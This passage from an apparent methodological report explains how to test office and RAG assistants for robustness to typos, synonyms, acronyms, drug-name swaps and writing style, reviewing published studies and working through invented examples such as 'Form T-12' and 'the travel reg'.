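### How much of the drop could come from bad synonyms

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface wording than on an abstract grasp of language, but their own example gives a reason to doubt this. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. Llama changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original options are names of theories, and replacing their words with ordinary synonyms means they no longer name those theories. Llama had instructions to leave specialist terms alone, and the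 researchers describe no human check of its work.

A simple calculation shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose that bad synonyms make a share d of the questions impossible, so that every model has to guess among four options, and that good synonyms do no harm at all. A model with an original accuracy of a per cent would then lose

> drop = d × (a − 25)

For GPT-5-mini, a is 80.0 and the drop is 9.3 points, so d is 17 per cent. Bad synonyms could explain the entire drop if they made about one question in six unanswerable. That rate is plausible, since human checkers in the FLUKE study rejected a quarter of GPT-4o's edits in the category that included synonyms. But a clumsy edit can leave a question answerable, and a model may recognise "Ladder of necessities" from the mention of Maslow. Bad synonyms could therefore account for anything from a small part of the drop to nearly all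 of it.

The same formula offers an explanation for the link with size on MMLU. A model that knows more answers has more to lose when a question becomes harder to understand. Dividing each drop by a − 25 gives the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost:

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop in points | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
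| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the larger model in each family did at least as well as the smaller one. The fact that small models lost fewer points on MMLU is not a good reason to choose one for an office assistant.

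The comparison with restructuring is also uneven. In the Maslow example, word replacement changed five words in the question and all four options, while restructuring left the options untouched. Part of the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points may reflect how much of the text changed rather than the type of change.

Other studies suggest that the effect is smaller when the replacement is an established term. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) swapped professional and lay medical terms and found that scores fell by an average of 1.4 points, with confidence intervals that largely overlapped those for the original questions. Adding false content lowered scores by 7.2 points. Alkaeed also concludes that models tend to withstand simple word swaps, though his "stethoscope" example casts some doubt on the swaps. Both studies used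 small or older models.

To find out how much of a drop in a model's accuracy comes from bad synonyms, a tester can give people who know the subject a sample of the original questions and a sample of the changed ones. If these people are also less accurate on the changed questions, those questions are faulty.

### Brand names and generic names of drugs

Drug names are a good source of exact synonyms, because an official register links each brand to its ingredient. Advil, for example, is a brand of ibuprofen. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called RABBITS, which uses such pairs to replace generic names with brand names in questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA.

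Even official synonyms needed several rounds of checking. Some brand names, such as "Today" and "Perform", are also everyday words. Others belong to veterinary products or to ointments, which make no sense in a question about an intravenous drug. The researchers kept 525 pairs from the register's 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brands. Two physicians then read the changed questions and removed any that had become ambiguous or illogical. The final test had 726 questions.

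The 23 models lost about 4 points on average. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6 to 69.7 per cent and GPT-4o from 90.4 to 87.4, while Gemini 1 Pro gained 4 points. Some figures look odd. GPT-3.5 scored 97.3 per cent on the original questions, well above the much stronger GPT-4o, and the researchers don't explain why.

The larger models matched brand names to generic names with over 97 per cent accuracy when asked directly, so not knowing the names cannot explain most of their drop in accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised benchmark questions, nearly all of which use generic names. They found 99 per cent of the MedQA test questions in one public training collection, but only 34 per cent of those from MedMCQA. If models depended on the memorised wording, the drop should have been larger on MedQA, but it was larger on MedMCQA. Familiarity with the names may matter more,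 since the typical generic name appeared about 137,000 times in the same collection and the typical brand name about 700 times.

Later work suggests another cause. Swapping a generic drug name for a brand name may remove a clue, even though both names mean the same drug. Many generic names have an ending that shows the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics, and brand names usually lack one. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented names with real endings and found that models often treated them as real drugs, describing "dimicillin", for example, as a treatment for bacterial infections. In a multiple-choice test of 653 real drugs, the model Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) likewise reports that models rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs. By contrast,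 changing "Form T-12" to "the Travel Report" adds a clue.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the RABBITS pairs to test whether models apply their knowledge of drug names when responding to requests. The researchers asked for texts that treated two names for one drug as different products, much like "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 complied in all 50 cases, although they could match the names in earlier tests. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall the facts first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused and gave the right reason in 94 per cent of cases.

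Where staff call the Finance Office "Accounts", a useful control question is "Why does Accounts process Form T-12 faster than the Finance Office?" The assistant should reply that they are the same office. If it invents a reason, its correct answers to ordinary synonym pairs are not enough to show that it consistently treats the two names as one.

None of these later studies repeats the swap test on a current flagship model. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) reports one case in which GPT-5 wrongly denied that an official US list includes Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined which names models use on their own. Among replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5 per cent used its brand name, Zoloft, when a clinician asked and 35.3 per cent when a patient asked. A scorer should therefore accept either name.

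### Collecting contextual synonyms

None of these experiments tested contextual synonyms directly. Kostić and colleagues replaced ordinary words and Gallifant and colleagues swapped registered names, so a loss of 4 or 8 points on their benchmarks is weak evidence of how an assistant would handle "the travel reg".

No dictionary or register lists an office's shorthand, so the tester has to get it from the people who use it:

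1. Describe a situation without naming the document: "A colleague wants to know where to find the deadline for Form T-12. What do you write?" If the tester asks what people call the Travel Policy, many will simply repeat the official name.
2. Look for shorthand in help-desk requests, chat messages and past questions to the assistant, with permission. People often don't notice their own shorthand and so may not mention it in an interview.
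3. For each expression, record who uses it, what they mean and in what situation. Travellers and finance staff may use the same words for different documents.
4. Show the expression to other colleagues, with and without its context, and ask what it refers to.

Suppose the office has three documents about travel. The Travel Policy contains the T-12 rule. Under the Travel Regulation, travellers must request approval at least 10 working days before departure, and under a travel memo, they must report a changed booking within 2 working days. The tester shows one group of 20 colleagues the question "What deadline does the travel reg set?" and shows another group of 20 the same question after the sentence "I have just come back from a trip." The numbers are invented.

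| Version | Travel Policy | Travel Regulation | Travel memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Without context | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Context raises the share of people who choose the Travel Policy from 40 to 90 per cent, so "the travel reg" is a contextual synonym for the policy. If 19 of 20 had chosen the policy without context, the phrase would be an established name within the office. The assistant should then be able to answer without asking what the phrase means, provided its documents or instructions explain it. If only 11 of 20 had chosen the policy with context, the tester would need a clearer context.

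Some of the colleagues should be new to the office, because long-serving staff may understand the phrase from undocumented habits that the assistant cannot fairly be expected to know.

### A set of three for "the travel reg"

The tester can now write the full term, the shorthand with context and the shorthand without context, and add a control item.

| Version | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
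| Full term | I have just come back from a trip. What deadline does the Travel Policy set? | Form T-12 within 5 working days of return |
| Shorthand with context | I have just come back from a trip. What deadline does the travel reg set? | The same answer |
| Shorthand without context | What deadline does the travel reg set? | A question about which document the employee means |
| Control | I am planning a trip. What deadline does the travel reg set? | A request for approval at least 10 working days before departure |

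The full-term question doesn't need the sentence about the trip, but includes it so that the question differs from the second one only in the document's name.

As with the clues for "TR", the context must not reveal too much. "What deadline does the travel reg set for Form T-12?" would be a poor item, because an assistant could find the deadline from the form number and ignore "the travel reg".

The control detects an assistant that always interprets "the travel reg" the same way. An assistant that always asks which document the employee means would pass the third item but fail the second and fourth, so the tester should never score the third item alone.

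The third item needs the most judgement. Since "reg" is short for "regulation", an assistant may answer with the 10-day deadline from the Travel Regulation. Nine of the 20 colleagues in the example read it that way, but the other 11 would have received the wrong deadline. As with "TR", the tester can decide in advance to accept a reply that covers every meaning, which here means listing all three deadlines with the names of their documents.

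## Effects on assistants that search documents first

The search stage of a RAG assistant ranks stored passages by how well they match the employee's question and sends the top few, often three to five, to the model. The employee sees only the final answer, and a search failure may produce the same wrong answer as a model failure.

### How a changed word affects the search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. If n of the N passages in a collection contain a word, a common formula for its weight is

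> weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

BM25 also adjusts for passage length and for how often the word occurs in the passage, but the example below leaves out both adjustments. Suppose the office has 1,000 passages, and an employee asks, "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?"

| Word | Passages that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| office | 500 | 0.7 |
| Form | 400 | 0.9 |
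| submit | 300 | 1.2 |
| travellers | 40 | 3.2 |
| T-12 | 2 | 6.0 |

The T-12 rule matches all five words and scores 12.0. A typo in "office" lowers its score by 0.7 points, while a typo in "T-12" lowers it by 6.0, half the total. After the second typo, a rule that travellers must submit Form E-4 to the same office would match the question equally well.

A word can therefore matter a lot to the search but little to the answer, or the reverse. Colleagues can answer this question with "travellers" blanked out, but the word has the second-largest weight in the search. "Within" decides the answer to the deadline question but is too common to affect the ranking much. To measure how much each word matters to the search, the tester can remove one word at a time and record how far the right passage drops in the ranking.

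Embedding search compares the list of numbers for the question, q, with the list for each passage, d. A common measure is

> similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The question and the passage need not share any words, so a search for "hand in" can find a rule that uses "submit". Keyword search would miss that match. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) call this weakness the vocabulary mismatch problem in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. The table shows how each factor is likely to affect the two kinds of search.

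| Change | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Typo: "travlelers" | Loses the word's whole weight | Embedding shifts, often only slightly |
| Acronym that no document contains: "TR" | Finds no match for it | Relies on what "TR" means in public text, which may not be "travel report" |
| Contextual synonym: "the travel reg" | Matches only "travel", which all three travel documents contain | Probably favours the Travel Regulation over the Travel Policy |
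| Reversed question: "Which form must travellers submit to the Finance Office?" | Lacks "T-12", the word with the most weight | Close to every rule about that office's forms |

When a reversed question asks for a full list, the number of passages the search returns also limits how complete the answer can be. If the Finance Office receives eight forms, each under a separate rule, and the search returns five passages, the model can find at most five of the forms, so its completeness cannot exceed 5/8.

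### How to find the stage that failed

Testers can check whether the model can answer from the right passage by pasting it into the prompt, as with reversal pairs. They also need a log of the search results to see whether the search found that passage.

| Right passage in the results? | Answer with the right passage supplied | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Right | Search |
| No | Wrong | Search and answering |
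| Yes | Right | The other passages distracted the model |
| Yes | Wrong | Answering |

The tester should repeat the question with the supplied passage a few times before settling on a cause.

If the search missed the passage, the model's best reply is that it could not find the answer. The scorer should then record a failed search and a correct response to it. *RARE* (2025), a proposed measure of robustness for RAG systems, follows the same principle when the model can't answer correctly without the search. If the model can, *RARE* requires a correct answer whatever the search returns. This requirement suits general knowledge better than office rules, because an assistant could get credit for guessing "the Finance Office" without having seen the rule.

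To divide a fall in accuracy between the two stages, the tester can swap the search results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, gave a model either the clean or the misspelled question, along with the passages that one or the other had found. Using the clean version at either stage improved the answers, and using it at both gave the best results. With invented figures for 100 questions, the four scores might be:

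| Question the model reads | Passages found by the clean question | Passages found by the misspelled question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 80% |
| Misspelled | 88% | 74% |

The typos lower accuracy by 18 points in all, from 92 to 74 per cent. Worse passages cost 12 points when the model reads the clean question and 14 when it reads the misspelled one. Misspellings in the question that the model reads cost 4 points with the better passages and 6 with the worse. Averaging each pair gives the split:

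> Search: (12 + 14) / 2 = 13 points
>
> Answering: (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points

In this example a better search would help much more than a better model.

### Experiments with misspelled and reworded questions

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the search and the model separately and then together. They misspelled 10 or 25 per cent of the words in each question, mostly by replacing letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and left stop words unchanged. The table gives recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that appeared in the first five results, for a keyword search and for BGE, an embedding search.

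| Questions | Search | Clean | 10% of words | 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (NQ) | Keyword | 35.9% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| | Embedding | 64.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Multi-step (HotpotQA) | Keyword | 60.8% | 54.3% | 41.9% |
| | Embedding | 71.8% | 62.9% | 47.8% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Keyword | 45.2% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| | Embedding | 36.1% | 30.4% | 27.8% |

NQ questions average about nine words, so the 10 per cent level means roughly one misspelled word per question. That lowered the embedding search's recall by almost 15 points.

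Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search withstands typos better, but their figures support this clearly only on HotpotQA. On NQ, at the 10 per cent level, keyword search lost fewer points than BGE (10 against 15) but a larger share of its original score (28 against 23 per cent). On BioASQ, it lost more by both measures. These mixed results are a reason for an office to compare the two on its own documents.

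Typos harmed the models much less than they harmed the search. When given the correct passages, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly recovered from typos at the 10 per cent level. When the models had no documents, typos lowered their scores sharply. Testing a model alone can therefore exaggerate the effect of typos on the model and miss the damage to the search.

BGE and the other embedding search in that study are older designs, and newer ones are often built on large language models. Li and colleagues compared six of these newer models with two older embedding models and BM25. The newer models handled misspellings better than the older ones, but synonyms remained difficult for every type of search. Paraphrases lowered performance most when questions were short, as office questions usually are. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) also found that embeddings built on large language models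 handle typos better. Some other embedding models did worse when only capitalization changed, so "tr" for "TR" is worth testing too.

None of these studies tested acronyms or contextual synonyms. The results for synonyms are the closest evidence, and they suggest a search that handles a typo like "travlelers" may still fail on shorthand like "the travel reg".

Typos do little harm when the question contains plenty of other information. *RAFT* (2026) tested how well systems find past cases that match a long troubleshooting conversation. Swapping two letters in 2 per cent of the longer words changed the success rate by no more than about 0.3 points. Adding one message about an unrelated problem lowered the success rate of an ordinary RAG system by 26 to 49 points. The typos were sparse, and a conversation often repeats its important words, while an employee's question may mention "T-12" only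 once.

Documents can also contain errors. In *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024), Sukmin Cho, Soyeong Jeong and colleagues searched for damaging document typos with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the most effective. The results show how bad the damage can get, but they don't measure how much a typical scan would cause. O'Brien lists low-quality scans as a separate document factor, so a tester who varies the spelling of the questions should keep the documents fixed.

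### The Wadhwani AI health chatbot

In *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, Kumar, Reddy and Reddy describe in detail a RAG chatbot that helps community health workers in India with questions about pregnancy and child health. They work at Wadhwani AI, an institute in New Delhi, and presented the study at a workshop in April 2025.

Public-health specialists wrote 509 questions from government training manuals and recorded the answer and page number for each. The researchers altered these to produce 48,828 test questions. For most kinds of change, the share of words altered ranged from under 10 per cent to 100 per cent. An OpenAI embedding model searched the manuals, and five language models answered from the top five results. The researchers told the models to give a fixed "no answer" reply if the results did not contain the answer.

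| Change | Fall in recall@5 | More "no answer" replies, GPT-4o-mini | More "no answer" replies, four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added letter | 4 points | 18% | 13–14% |
| Missing letter | 7 points | 17% | 11–12% |
| Neighbouring key | 6 points | 21% | 14–16% |
| Swapped letters | 4 points | 17% | 12–13% |
| Split word | 5 points | 11% | 6–8% |
| Similar-sounding word | 8 points | 27% | 22–26% |
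| Misspelled medical term | 6 points | 9% | 7–9% |
| Paraphrase | 5 points | 8% | 1–4% |

The text gives the average fall in recall as 4 per cent, but the eight values in the table average between 5 and 6 points. The medical-term row is the most useful for planning a test, because recall fell as much with errors in only one term per question as it did when neighbouring-key typos could affect many words.

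Kumar and colleagues do not say whether the "no answer" percentages are percentage points or increases relative to the original number of refusals. If they are percentage points, GPT-4o-mini declined about 17 more questions in every 100, but the search lost the right page for only 4 to 8, so the model must have declined many questions despite having the right page. If they are relative increases, the lost pages could account for all the extra refusals. Giving the model the right page directly would have shown whether the search was responsible.

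GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the specialists' answers equally well for clean and changed questions, scoring 0.73 out of 1 in both cases. However, these scores measure only the quality of the answers given and leave out "no answer" replies. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 clean questions and 63 of the changed ones equally well, its score stays the same even though 17 fewer users get an answer.

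The researchers also asked 533 questions about unrelated subjects, such as sport and banking, for which "no answer" was the right reply. GPT-4o-mini gave that reply to 532 of them, and Mistral 7B to only 71 per cent. A tester needs both sets of questions, because an assistant that declines every question would get a perfect score on the unrelated ones.

Health workers also recorded 1,026 spoken questions in Hindi, which speech-recognition software turned into text. "No answer" replies rose by 4 to 8 per cent. The software tended to get medical terms wrong, for example writing "chlorostem" for "colostrum" (the first breast milk) and "X physia" for "asphyxia". When users dictate their questions, the software may therefore garble the words that are most important for the search.

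### Assistants that decide whether to search

Some assistants search only for questions that the model classifies as needing more information. Rewording a question can therefore change whether they search at all. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues asked 12 people to reword 600 questions without changing the meaning. The rewording changed whether a model chose to search in up to 55 per cent of cases.

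Spelling errors lowered the accuracy of QwQ, a model with 32 billion parameters, from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent on a set of multi-step questions. The errors were heavy. For example, one question about the child of a film's director became "Who is ght childer ar the directer". The loss was about as large with an embedding search as with a keyword search.

This kind of assistant could skip the search and answer the T-12 question from general expectations about offices. The log should therefore record whether the assistant searched, and testers should run the same wording several times to measure how often that decision changes.

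### Correcting or rewriting the question first

The obvious remedy is to correct the question before searching, but an ordinary spelling checker can reject specialist terms that are not in its dictionary. Perçin and colleagues give the example of "agentic", a recent AI term that many checkers flag. Form codes and local acronyms carry the same risk. *Sandwich Reasoning* (2026) notes that people also type wrong words and put words in the wrong order, so correctors must handle more than misspellings.

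A language model can use context to correct a question, but it may also change questions that were already right. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six question sets. They scored the answers by word overlap with the correct ones (F1, out of 100) and compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | All questions clean | One question in five misspelled |
|---|---|---|
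| Ordinary RAG | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| A model corrects every question | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| Search trained on misspelled questions | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| That search, plus a corrector trained to use its results | 42.3 | 40.2 |

The first row understates the effect of misspellings, because four in five questions in the last column had none. The average fell by 3.8 points, which means a fall of about 19 points on the misspelled questions (3.8 / 0.2). Roughly three in ten words in those questions had errors, so a single typo would probably do less harm.

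Correcting every question lowered the score on clean questions by 14 points and, by the same arithmetic, barely raised it on misspelled ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual wording with something more common. The set-up may also be partly responsible, because another method in the study, which searches with an answer the model has made up, scored only 12.8 on clean questions, which is suspiciously low. Current models may correct more carefully, but the results show why testers need to run clean questions through a corrector as well as misspelled ones.

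Whether correction is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain typos. If m is that share,

> Net change = m × gain on misspelled questions − (1 − m) × loss on clean questions

An estimated 14 per cent of health searches contain typos. At that rate, a spelling corrector that gains 10 points on misspelled questions does more harm than good if it loses more than about 1.6 points on correctly spelled ones.

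The tester should also check the corrected text itself, using items that it ought to leave alone:

| Employee types | Right treatment |
|---|---|
| "travlelers" | Correct to "travellers" |
| "summit Form T-12" | Correct to "submit Form T-12" |
| "Form T-21", a real form | Leave unchanged |
| "a TR after a trip" | Expand to "travel report" |
| "a TR" | Leave open, or search for both meanings |
| "the travel reg", with no context | Leave open, or search all three travel documents |

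The last three rows involve query rewriting, which replaces the user's words with ones that the documents are more likely to contain. A rewriter can use a glossary to expand "TR" to "travel report". But if it does this when "TR" is ambiguous, the model receives a clear question and has no reason to ask which document the employee meant. The assistant then fails an item that it might have passed without the rewriter.

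A safer design searches with both the original and the rewritten question, then gives the model the combined results and the employee's original wording. If the rewriter wrongly changes "T-21" to "T-12", the search with the original question can still find the right rule, and the model can identify which form the employee asked about.

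## Effects on advice, tone and other open-ended answers

Employees also ask an assistant what they should do, and a reply can be factually correct and still be bad advice. Suppose an employee writes, "I've lost the hotel receipt from my trip. What should I do about Form T-12?" Under the office handbook, travellers should submit the form on time and send any missing receipt later.

| Question | Possible reply |
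|---|---|
| Clean | Submit Form T-12 to the Finance Office within 5 working days of your return, and send the receipt when you have it. |
| Misspelled ("recipet") | Form T-12 goes to the Finance Office within 5 working days of return. Ask the hotel for a copy of the receipt, then submit both together. |

A scorer who checks only for the office and the deadline would mark both replies correct. But an employee who follows the second may wait for the hotel and miss the deadline. Replies can also differ in length, friendliness and the warnings they include, which a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure.

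### A factorial test of writing style

*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript submitted to the Association for Computational Linguistics, measured differences of this kind in advice about graduate schools. It appears to be unpublished, so its figures may not have passed peer review.

The researchers wrote ten requests for advice, each from an applicant in a different field, such as law, medicine or fine arts. They kept each applicant's grades, test scores and experience fixed and varied three properties of the writing:

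- Complexity had four levels, from simple to highly formal.
- Word confusions, such as "except" for "accept" or "could of" for "could have", had three levels: none, 2–3 and 5–7 per request.
- Typos had four levels: none, and 5, 12 or 20 per cent of the eligible words.

They measured complexity with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

> grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

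The four levels covered grades 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13–20. The formula uses only the length of sentences and words, so a higher grade does not mean a harder subject. For example, "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?" has a grade of 6.7 because it has 8 words and, read aloud, 13 syllables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each request at the levels the researchers had not written, and a second model checked that the facts and the question were unchanged.

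A factorial design tests every combination of levels, here 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 versions of each request. Every typo level occurs equally often with every complexity level, so the effect of one does not distort the estimate for the other. Phrasing the basic request in three ways brought the total to 1,440 prompts. Four low-cost chat models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Mistral Small) answered each prompt three times. Five attempts failed, leaving 17,275 replies.

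The researchers measured the replies in three ways:

- A program counted the words and the schools named, using a list of more than 200 US programmes, and looked up each school's prestige in a ranking.
- A sentiment classifier, a small model that separates positive from negative text, rated how positive each reply sounded.
- GPT-5.4 Nano graded replies from 1 to 5 for encouragement, respect and specificity. It saw only the reply, so errors in the applicant's message could not influence the grade directly.

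### What typos and complexity changed

The table shows the average change from the lowest to the highest level of each factor. The researchers adjusted these figures for prompt length, which matters only for complexity.

| Measure | Complexity | Typos | Word confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | +24 | −27 | −13 |
| Schools named | −1.3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Prestige of the schools (maximum 100) | +1.1 | No clear change | No clear change |
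| Specificity (1 to 5) | −0.43 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Positive tone (−1 to 1) | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Encouragement (1 to 5) | No clear change | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The researchers conclude that typos and word confusions make replies shorter and warmer without changing their substance. The increase in warmth is statistically significant but tiny. The 0.08 rise in encouragement is equivalent to about one reply in 12 moving up one point, and few users would notice it.

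There is fairly strong evidence that typos did not change the *number* of schools the models named. The manuscript gives no margin of error here, but its other margins imply that the heaviest typos moved the average by at most about a quarter of a school. However, the number does not show which schools the models named. If a clean request produces five schools and a misspelled one produces five others of similar prestige, neither measure changes. Shorter replies may also have left out warnings about costs or application dates, which the program did not count.

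To score 4 out of 5 for specificity, a reply must give reasons tied to the applicant's profile, but the grading model never saw the profile. It could check whether a reply mentioned the applicant's test score, but not whether the score was correct or the school suitable.

The design could also have shown whether typos matter more in a formal letter than in a casual note, but the researchers' analysis adds up the separate effects of the three factors and leaves out such combinations. These are worth checking because Liu and colleagues found that typos and second-language English generally do more harm together.

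### Prompt length and the number of schools

The effect of complexity on the number of schools named depends on how the researchers treated prompt length. The most formal requests averaged 162 words, while the other three levels averaged 115 to 118. Before any adjustment, three of the four models named more schools as complexity rose. The table gives the change per level.

| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for prompt length |
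|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.17 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.17 | −0.35 |
| Mistral Small | −0.34 | −0.76 |
| All four | +0.27 | −0.44 |

The adjustment estimates how many schools each extra word in a prompt adds, then subtracts that amount. But prompt length also varied with the applicant's field, and a model may name more law schools than art schools for reasons unrelated to length. The formula has no term for field, so it may subtract the wrong amount. People who write formally may also write more, in which case the unadjusted increase is closer to what they would see. A tester can avoid the problem by writing all versions at the same length.

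About a quarter of the replies (4,351) named no school on the list, so a fall in the average could mean shorter lists or more replies that named none. The researchers found a small rise in prestige with complexity when they left these replies out, but the rise disappeared when they counted the missing schools as zero prestige.

The fall in specificity is better supported, because it appears both without the adjustment (0.11 points) and with it (0.43 points), though its size is uncertain.

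### The same changes on benchmark questions

The researchers applied the same 48 combinations to questions with known answers. Typos in up to 20 per cent of eligible words lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, by about 0.6 points. GPT-5.4 Mini lost the most, about 1.4 points. The typos had no clear effect on HotpotQA or on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

These losses are far smaller than the average of 14.7 points that *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reported for GPT-5.4 in its "Thinking" mode. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference. The style researchers kept only the 13 to 18 per cent of questions that a model could rewrite cleanly at all four levels of complexity, and these may have been unusually plain.

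For complexity, the average accuracy of the four models was:

| Benchmark | Grades 4–6 | Grades 7–9 | Grades 10–12 | Grades 13–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73.8% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 97.6% |

The researchers conclude that moderately complex wording works best. The ARC-Challenge results fit this conclusion, but on GSM8K all four models did worst at grades 10–12, one of the two middle levels. The GSM8K set had 100 questions, so a single faulty rewrite that misled every model would lower the average by one point. A few such rewrites could explain the dip as well as style could.

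### Typos in messages from patients

A change in advice matters more when the user is ill. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give patients different advice when only non-medical features of the message change. They used 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine kinds of change, including typos, extra spaces, capital letters, hesitant or colourful language and a different gender for the patient. For the typos, they inserted or replaced letters at 3 per cent of positions in the text.

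GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med wrote free-text replies, with three runs per message. The smaller Llama 3 model then labelled every reply, including its own, yes or no on three points: whether the reply recommended that the patient manage at home, whether it recommended a clinic visit, and whether it recommended a resource such as a test, scan or referral. This turned open-ended advice into decisions that the researchers could compare.

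Since the same message can produce different advice on different runs, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit:

> extra changes = share of clean–changed pairs that differ − share of clean–repeat pairs that differ

They calculated this for changes in either direction, for changes towards less care, and for changes towards less care that were wrong according to clinicians' answers. The table gives the results for typos in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

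| Recommendation | Either direction | Towards less care | Wrongly towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | +7.0* | +1.0 | +1.8* |
| Visit a clinic | +3.1* | +1.9* | +1.1 |
| Test, scan or referral | +0.9* | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, which is how 1.8 can exceed 1.0.

Typos clearly made the advice about managing at home less stable, but did not clearly push it towards less care. Most of the seven points of extra changes seem to have been towards more care, with models no longer telling patients to stay at home. Colourful language, such as an added "Oh god", had a more worrying effect, producing 12.9 points of extra changes, 6.5 of them towards less care.

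Readers can easily mistake less stable advice for advice that shifts in one direction. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reported that altered messages made models 7–9 per cent more likely to recommend self-management, but that range covers extra changes in either direction. Changes towards self-management increased by about 4.6 points on average. For typos, the increase was 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6.

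Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though wrong recommendations to reduce care became more common. This can happen if other errors, such as recommending unnecessary appointments, become rarer, but the risk to patients still rises.

Two further tests in the study are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token each time, which should remove most random variation. They write that the advice then changed in 24 per cent of cases on average, and they assume it would not have varied without edits. But for advice about managing at home, their results list 24.0 per cent for unedited messages and 24.8 per cent for messages with typos. If the first figure is a true baseline, typos added less than one percentage point.

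The other test asked for a diagnosis in 1,333 medical cases, presented as written descriptions, summaries or simulated conversations. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. The drop was 7.0 points with the written descriptions and 6.5 in the longer conversations, although the researchers say that conversation amplifies the problem.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Typos left the measured substance of graduate-school advice unchanged but altered medical advice. The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this:

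| | Graduate-school advice | Patient messages |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest schools | Choose between home care, a visit and tests |
| Models | Low-cost models of 2026 | GPT-4, Llama 3 and a medical model |
| Typos | Mostly likely slips, with numbers protected | Random letters, including capitals inside words |
| Measure | Averages over all replies | Changes between individual replies |

The measure may account for much of the contrast. An average can stay still while individual replies change in opposite directions, as the advice about managing at home largely did. The graduate-school researchers could look for the same instability in their own data by comparing the lists of schools, A and B, in two replies:

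> overlap = schools in both A and B / schools in A or B

Suppose an assistant recommends five schools in reply to a clean request, and two of those plus three new ones in reply to a misspelled version. Both lists have five schools, but they share only two of the eight schools named in total, an overlap of 25 per cent. If two replies to the same clean request usually overlap by 60 per cent, the typos have changed the advice. If replies to the same clean request also overlap by 25 per cent, the difference is ordinary variation.

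The task also matters, because a patient's case may lie close to the boundary between staying at home and seeing a doctor, where a slight shift in the model's assessment reverses the advice, while a similar shift might add or remove one school from a list. The newer models may also cope better with typos, and random capitals inside words may confuse a model more than common slips do. Neither study can separate these explanations. That would require running the same models and typos on both tasks and scoring the answers the same way.

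The share of words with errors probably explains less. In the printed example of a misspelled patient message, 4 of 30 words (13 per cent) contain an error, which is within the range of typo levels in the graduate-school study.

### Defining a material change before the test

A material change is one that could lead the user to do something different or to miss something important. The tester should define it for each question before seeing any replies, with help from the people responsible for the rule. For the lost receipt, the definition might be:

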